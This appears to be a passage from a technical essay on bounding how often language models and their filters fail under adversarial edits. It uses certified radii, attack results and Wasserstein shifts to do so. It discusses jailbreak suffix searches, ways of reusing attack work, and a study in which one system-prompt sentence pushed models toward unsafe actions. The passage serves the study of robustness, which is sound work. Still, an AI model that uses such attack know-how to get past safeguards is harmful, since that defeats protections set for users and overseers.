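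A lower bound is easy to calculate if a detector computes a sentence embedding e and flags the text when w·e + b is at least zero. For a flagged text, the distance from e to the boundary is (w·e + b)/‖w‖. The detector flags every text whose embedding is closer to e than that, so this distance is a valid lower bound. But which texts count as close depends on the encoder. If softening a request moves its embedding a long way, the softer version counts as distant, although people would say that it means the same. Tramèr and colleagues' argument implies that no encoder can avoid such errors entirely unless it already solves the detection problem.

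The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of effort because it depends on the attack. An attacker who knows a prompt that always works needs only one attempt. For a fixed attack, the number mostly separates easy requests from hard ones. If each of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's requests had the same 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, three attempts would break 92% of them. Twenty attempts broke only 88%, so some requests must be much harder than others.

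If no permitted prompt succeeds with probability above p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is at most np. An attacker therefore needs at least 1/(2p) attempts to have an even chance of success, which is 500 attempts when p = 0.001. But this lower bound depends on proving the limit p for a specific set of permitted prompts, and the sets for which such proofs exist are mostly small neighbourhoods measured in edits.

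The same problem is worse when difficulty is measured by computation, because a lower bound would have to rule out every way of finding a failing prompt with less computation. Computer scientists can rarely prove such statements even for simple problems, and the assumptions they use instead can turn out to be false, as one about 3-SAT did in 2026.

The amount of computation an attack uses can also mislead evaluators about the model. Boreiko and colleagues ran their best attack on Llama-2-7B behind each of two filters, one based on token pairs and the other on Llama 2's own perplexity. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but it used 4.5 times as much computation with the perplexity filter. An evaluator with a fixed limit on computation could have concluded that the perplexity filter was safer.

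Attackers can also reuse work from earlier requests. Chen and colleagues start each search from the suffix that worked for the previous request. When they started every search from the same initial suffix instead, success within 100 steps fell from 88% to 36%. Measured that way, each new request would seem harder to break, even though the model and its filter were the same.

### Where counting edits works well

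Edit distance is exact and easy to check. Two evaluators with the same tokenizer get the same number for the same pair of texts, without needing a judge or another model. The texts within a given number of edits also form an explicit, finite set, which enumeration relies on. Smoothing proofs rely on knowing exactly how many tokens can differ.

Some threats consist of small edits. People make typos, and spammers misspell words to get past filters. In a form or a machine-generated log, most of the text may be fixed, so an attacker can change only a few fields. Guarantees for appended text suit systems where an attacker can add words only at the end. In all these cases, the edit limit describes what can happen to the input, so a certificate for that limit is useful in practice.

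A small distance to failure is also informative when an attacker has more freedom. If three edits break a model, anyone able to make those edits can break it, whatever else they could do. But a large distance doesn't show that a model is hard to break, because an attacker may be able to reach a failure 500 edits away by copying a template from a website.

*History Anchors* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios. In each, the models read a history of three harmful steps and then chose one of four actions. None chose an unsafe action. When one sentence was added to the system prompt asking for behaviour consistent with the history, they chose unsafe actions in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The harmful history is an unusual starting point, but the added sentence is plain English that a developer might write for innocent reasons. Edit distance doesn't distinguish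 it from a gibberish suffix of the same length, which nobody would type by accident.

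## What do many brackets say about the probability of failure?

A single bracket gives little information about how often a model will fail in use. With brackets for many prompts, an evaluator can bound the share of prompts on which a few edits would make the model fail, and how often the model could fail after users or attackers change what they send.

### Shares at a fixed number of edits

Suppose every prompt x in a set has bounds L(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ U(x), and we want the share of prompts that someone can make fail within r edits. Every prompt with U(x) ≤ r belongs to that share, because an attack has already broken it within r edits. Every prompt in the share also has L(x) ≤ r, because a larger L(x) would rule out the failure. Therefore

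share with U ≤ r  ≤  share with d ≤ r  ≤  share with L ≤ r.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same relation for accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound on accuracy and certificates give a lower bound, the reverse of the bounds they give on the probability of failure.

In Jia and colleagues' tests of an interval-trained convolutional network, between 25.0% and 25.8% of film reviews fail for some choice of synonyms. The bracket is much wider for Abad Rocamora and colleagues' news classifier, where between 53.5% and 86.1% of inputs fail within two character edits.

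In an example with ten equally likely prompts, the model fails on none of them unedited, so L = 1 for each, and nobody has proved a higher lower bound. Attacks give U = 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8, 20 and 20 for eight of the prompts and find no failing text for the other two. The share of prompts that can fail within four edits is therefore between 40% and 100%.

### From a fixed limit to an average

A fixed limit allows the same number of edits on every prompt, but real changes are uneven: most users may write as before while a few rewrite their requests completely. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits the average size of the change. An attacker can then leave a prompt alone if it already fails or would take too many edits, and use the saved edits on prompts that are easier to make fail.

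An attack that makes at most r edits to each prompt also makes at most r on average, so an average limit of r allows every attack that a fixed limit of r allows, as well as others. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) uses this relation to bound the risk under a fixed limit by the worst-case risk under an average limit.

The average needs a precise definition. Let P be the distribution of prompts before the change and Q the distribution afterwards. A plan π(x, x′) records how much probability moves from text x to text x′, so that the amounts leaving each text match P and the amounts arriving match Q. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of edits in the best plan:

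W(P, Q) = min over π of Σ π(x, x′) D(x, x′).

Suppose half of all requests are "boil water" and half are "boil rice", and later 80% are "boil water" and 20% are "boil rice". Changing 30% of all requests from "rice" to "water" takes 0.3 edits per request. Changing every "rice" to "water" and 20% of all requests from "water" to "rice" gives the same split but takes 0.7. The distance is the smaller number, 0.3.

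A fixed limit corresponds to the ∞-Wasserstein distance, a variant that measures the largest move instead of the average. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that adversarial robustness is equivalent to a statistical testing problem defined with this variant.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, explain why a more familiar measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, works badly here. It compares the probability of each outcome under two distributions but ignores how close the outcomes are. They took a photograph that had lost contrast and compared its distribution of greys with that of the true picture and that of a version too dark to make out. The dark version was closer by Kullback–Leibler divergence (2.33 against 5.05), while the true picture was closer by Wasserstein distance (30.7 against 84.0).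 A limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence also excludes any text that had zero probability before. With ten known prompts, an attacker under such a limit could change how often each prompt appears but could not edit any of them.

### Moving the nearest prompts first

Let ρ be the maximum average number of edits allowed in a shift. We want the largest probability that Q can assign to the failure set F while W(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

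For any plan, let s(x) be the share of x's probability that ends up in F. The failure probability after the shift is E[s(x)], averaged over the original prompts. Getting from x into F takes at least d(x) edits, so the plan costs at least E[s(x)·d(x)]. Some plan costs exactly that much, namely the one that sends the share s(x) to the nearest failing text and leaves the rest of x unchanged. The problem is therefore to

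maximise E[s(x)] subject to E[s(x)·d(x)] ≤ ρ and 0 ≤ s(x) ≤ 1.

This is another knapsack problem, like the one behind the smoothing bound. Every unit of probability moved into F adds the same amount to the total, so the best plan starts with the prompts closest to F. For the last prompt within reach, the shift may move only part of the probability, by editing the prompt only some of the time.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and Gao and Kleywegt independently proved results of this kind for spaces general enough to include texts under an edit distance. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, state the answer for N equally likely points. Sort the prompts by distance. The shift has Nρ edits to spend in total. If these pay for the j nearest prompts and leave m edits towards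 the next, whose distance is d′, the worst failure probability is

(j + m/d′) / N.

Blanchet and Murthy also give the answer as a minimum:

min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + E[max(0, 1 − λ·d(x))].

Here λ is the penalty for each edit. Any value of λ gives a valid upper bound, so a verifier doesn't have to find the best one. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of duality to connect certificates for networks with Wasserstein shifts.

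### What six edits can buy

We rarely know d(x), but we can use either of its bounds in the formula. Since U(x) is at least as large as d(x), substituting it cannot raise the maximum, so the result is a lower bound on the worst failure probability. Substituting L(x), which is at most d(x), gives an upper bound.

For the ten prompts above, take ρ = 0.6, which allows six edits in total.

| Distance used | What six edits buy | Worst failure probability |
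|---|---|---|
| U | two prompts at 2 edits each, and half of one at 4 | 2.5/10 = 0.25 |
| L | six prompts at 1 edit each | 6/10 = 0.6 |

The worst failure probability lies between 0.25 and 0.6. Anyone can check the lower figure by building the shifted distribution, which always replaces the two nearest prompts with the failing texts the attack found, and replaces a third prompt half the time. By contrast, a fixed limit of 0.6 edits on each prompt would allow no edits.

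Other budgets give these bounds:

| Average edits, ρ | Lower bound, from U | Upper bound, from L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1 |

One can also fix the failure probability and ask how large a shift is needed to reach it. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann show that the smallest budget is the sum of the smallest distances, one for each prompt that must fail, divided by N. For half of the ten prompts to fail, the five smallest distances give a budget of 5/10 = 0.5 edits using L and 20/10 = 2 edits using U, so the true budget is between 0.5 and 2 edits.

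Kumar, Levine and colleagues applied the nearest-first rule to images. They attacked every image, kept only the successful changes smaller than a cutoff, and left the other images unchanged. As they raised the cutoff, the average change grew and an undefended classifier's accuracy fell. This is the same calculation as the one with U, except that they measured changes to pixels instead of token edits.

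### When the bounds are weak

For a classifier, establishing L = 1 takes only one run per prompt. If L = 1 for every prompt, the upper bound on the probability of failure is ρ, which reaches 1 when the shift allows an average of one edit per prompt.

That is enough to limit failures from occasional typos. If users mistype one token in 200 and prompts average 20 tokens, ρ is 0.1, and at most a tenth of prompts can fail. Rewording takes more edits. Putting a short request into the past tense can take two to five word edits, so if a quarter of users did this at four edits each, ρ would already be one, and the bound would not rule out every prompt failing.

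Better certificates lower the upper bound in proportion. If L = 3 for every prompt, the bound at ρ = 0.6 falls from 0.6 to 0.2. But the average L isn't enough to calculate the bound. If five of the ten prompts have L = 1 and the other five have L = 5, the average is still 3, but six edits cover all of the first five prompts and a fifth of another, so the bound is 0.52. An evaluator therefore needs the certified radius for each prompt, not just an average like the 2.02 that Chen and colleagues report for the GPT-4o detector.

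A prompt with L = 0 is worse still, because the formula counts it as a failure even when ρ = 0. If every prompt has L = 0, the upper bound is 1 for every ρ. For chat models that sample from the full distribution, every prompt has L = 0 unless the evaluator sets a minimum failure probability p, because any prompt can produce a harmful reply.

With such a threshold, the formula bounds the probability of drawing a prompt that fails at least p of the time, not the probability of a harmful reply. Suppose p = 0.1 and the worst shift makes between 0.25 and 0.6 of the prompts count as failures. The worst probability of a harmful reply is then at least 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. It is at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, because the remaining prompts can still fail up to a tenth of the time.

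On the attack side, prompts with no known failure add nothing to the lower bound. With two such prompts out of ten, the bound never rises above 0.8, however large the budget. Dropping them from the set can make the bound invalid. The other eight prompts would share 4.8 edits, and the formula would give 2.2/8 = 0.275, but the true answer is 0.25 if the two unbroken prompts can't fail and the other values of U are exact. Assigning the unbroken prompts a placeholder distance, as La Malfa and colleagues did in their averages, would be wrong for the same reason.

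Loose attack bounds have a smaller effect. For undefended chat models, Chen and colleagues' attack gives U = 20 on all 50 requests, while L = 1. At ρ = 0.6, the formula gives a range from 0.03 to 0.6. Halving the length of the successful suffixes would double the lower end of the range to 0.06.

### Bounding the shift without individual distances

Kumar, Levine and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability that doesn't require the distance to failure of any single input. The model answers each input from one noisy copy. Suppose that the probability of any event differs by at most ψ(t) between the noisy copies of two inputs at distance t, and that ψ is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly. Then any shift with average size ρ changes the failure probability by at most ψ(ρ). Because ψ is concave, an attacker can't exceed this bound by concentrating the edits on a few inputs.

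The experiments used only images, but token masking also meets the conditions. Computing a certificate for an image from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. The argument behind the masking certificates gives ψ(t) = 1 − β^t when the noise masks each token with probability β. The table shows the largest possible rise in the failure probability for substitutions.

| Average substitutions, ρ | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
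|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Unlike the bound from L = 1, this one is still informative above one edit per prompt. But with as much masking as β = 0.9, the model may fail often even before any shift, and the bound limits only the increase in the probability of failure.

### From a sample to all prompts

So far we have treated the ten prompts as the whole distribution. If they are a random sample from a larger population, both bounds need a margin for sampling error.

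For a fixed limit on the number of edits, this is the same problem as estimating the share of flagged copies in smoothing, and a Clopper–Pearson bound applies here too. Attacks broke four of the ten prompts within four edits, from which we can conclude with 99% confidence only that at least 9% of the population of prompts can fail within four edits.

The upper bound for an average budget is also looser. None of the ten prompts fails unedited, but the population may contain prompts that do, and those failures use none of the budget. The table therefore raises the bound of 0.6 by the largest share of such prompts that is consistent with the sample at 99% confidence.

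| Prompts sampled, none failing | Possible share already failing | Upper bound at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.605 |

The lower bound of 0.25 is harder to correct, because the sample determines both how many prompts the shift moves and how far it moves them. An evaluator can choose the cutoff distance on one sample and then estimate both quantities on a fresh one.

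Each smoothing certificate also has some chance of being wrong. An evaluator who wants 99% confidence that all 50 of Chen and colleagues' radii are correct could require 99.98% confidence in each. Where the detector flags all of a million copies, the masking radii stay at 4 for β = 0.1 and 7 for β = 0.25 under this stricter standard.

A margin for sampling error does not correct for sampling from the wrong population. Chen and colleagues drew their requests at random from AdvBench, so their results can generalise to AdvBench but not to the messages that a chat service receives.

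The evaluator also has to choose ρ. Blanchet and Murthy note that any plan for turning one distribution into another gives a valid upper limit on the distance between them, so the evaluator could pair last month's prompts with this month's and average the number of edits between paired prompts. For free text, this limit will usually be far above one edit, even if users' habits haven't changed, because two samples of prompts have few texts in common. A ρ based on a known source of small changes, such as a measured rate of typos, is easier to justify.
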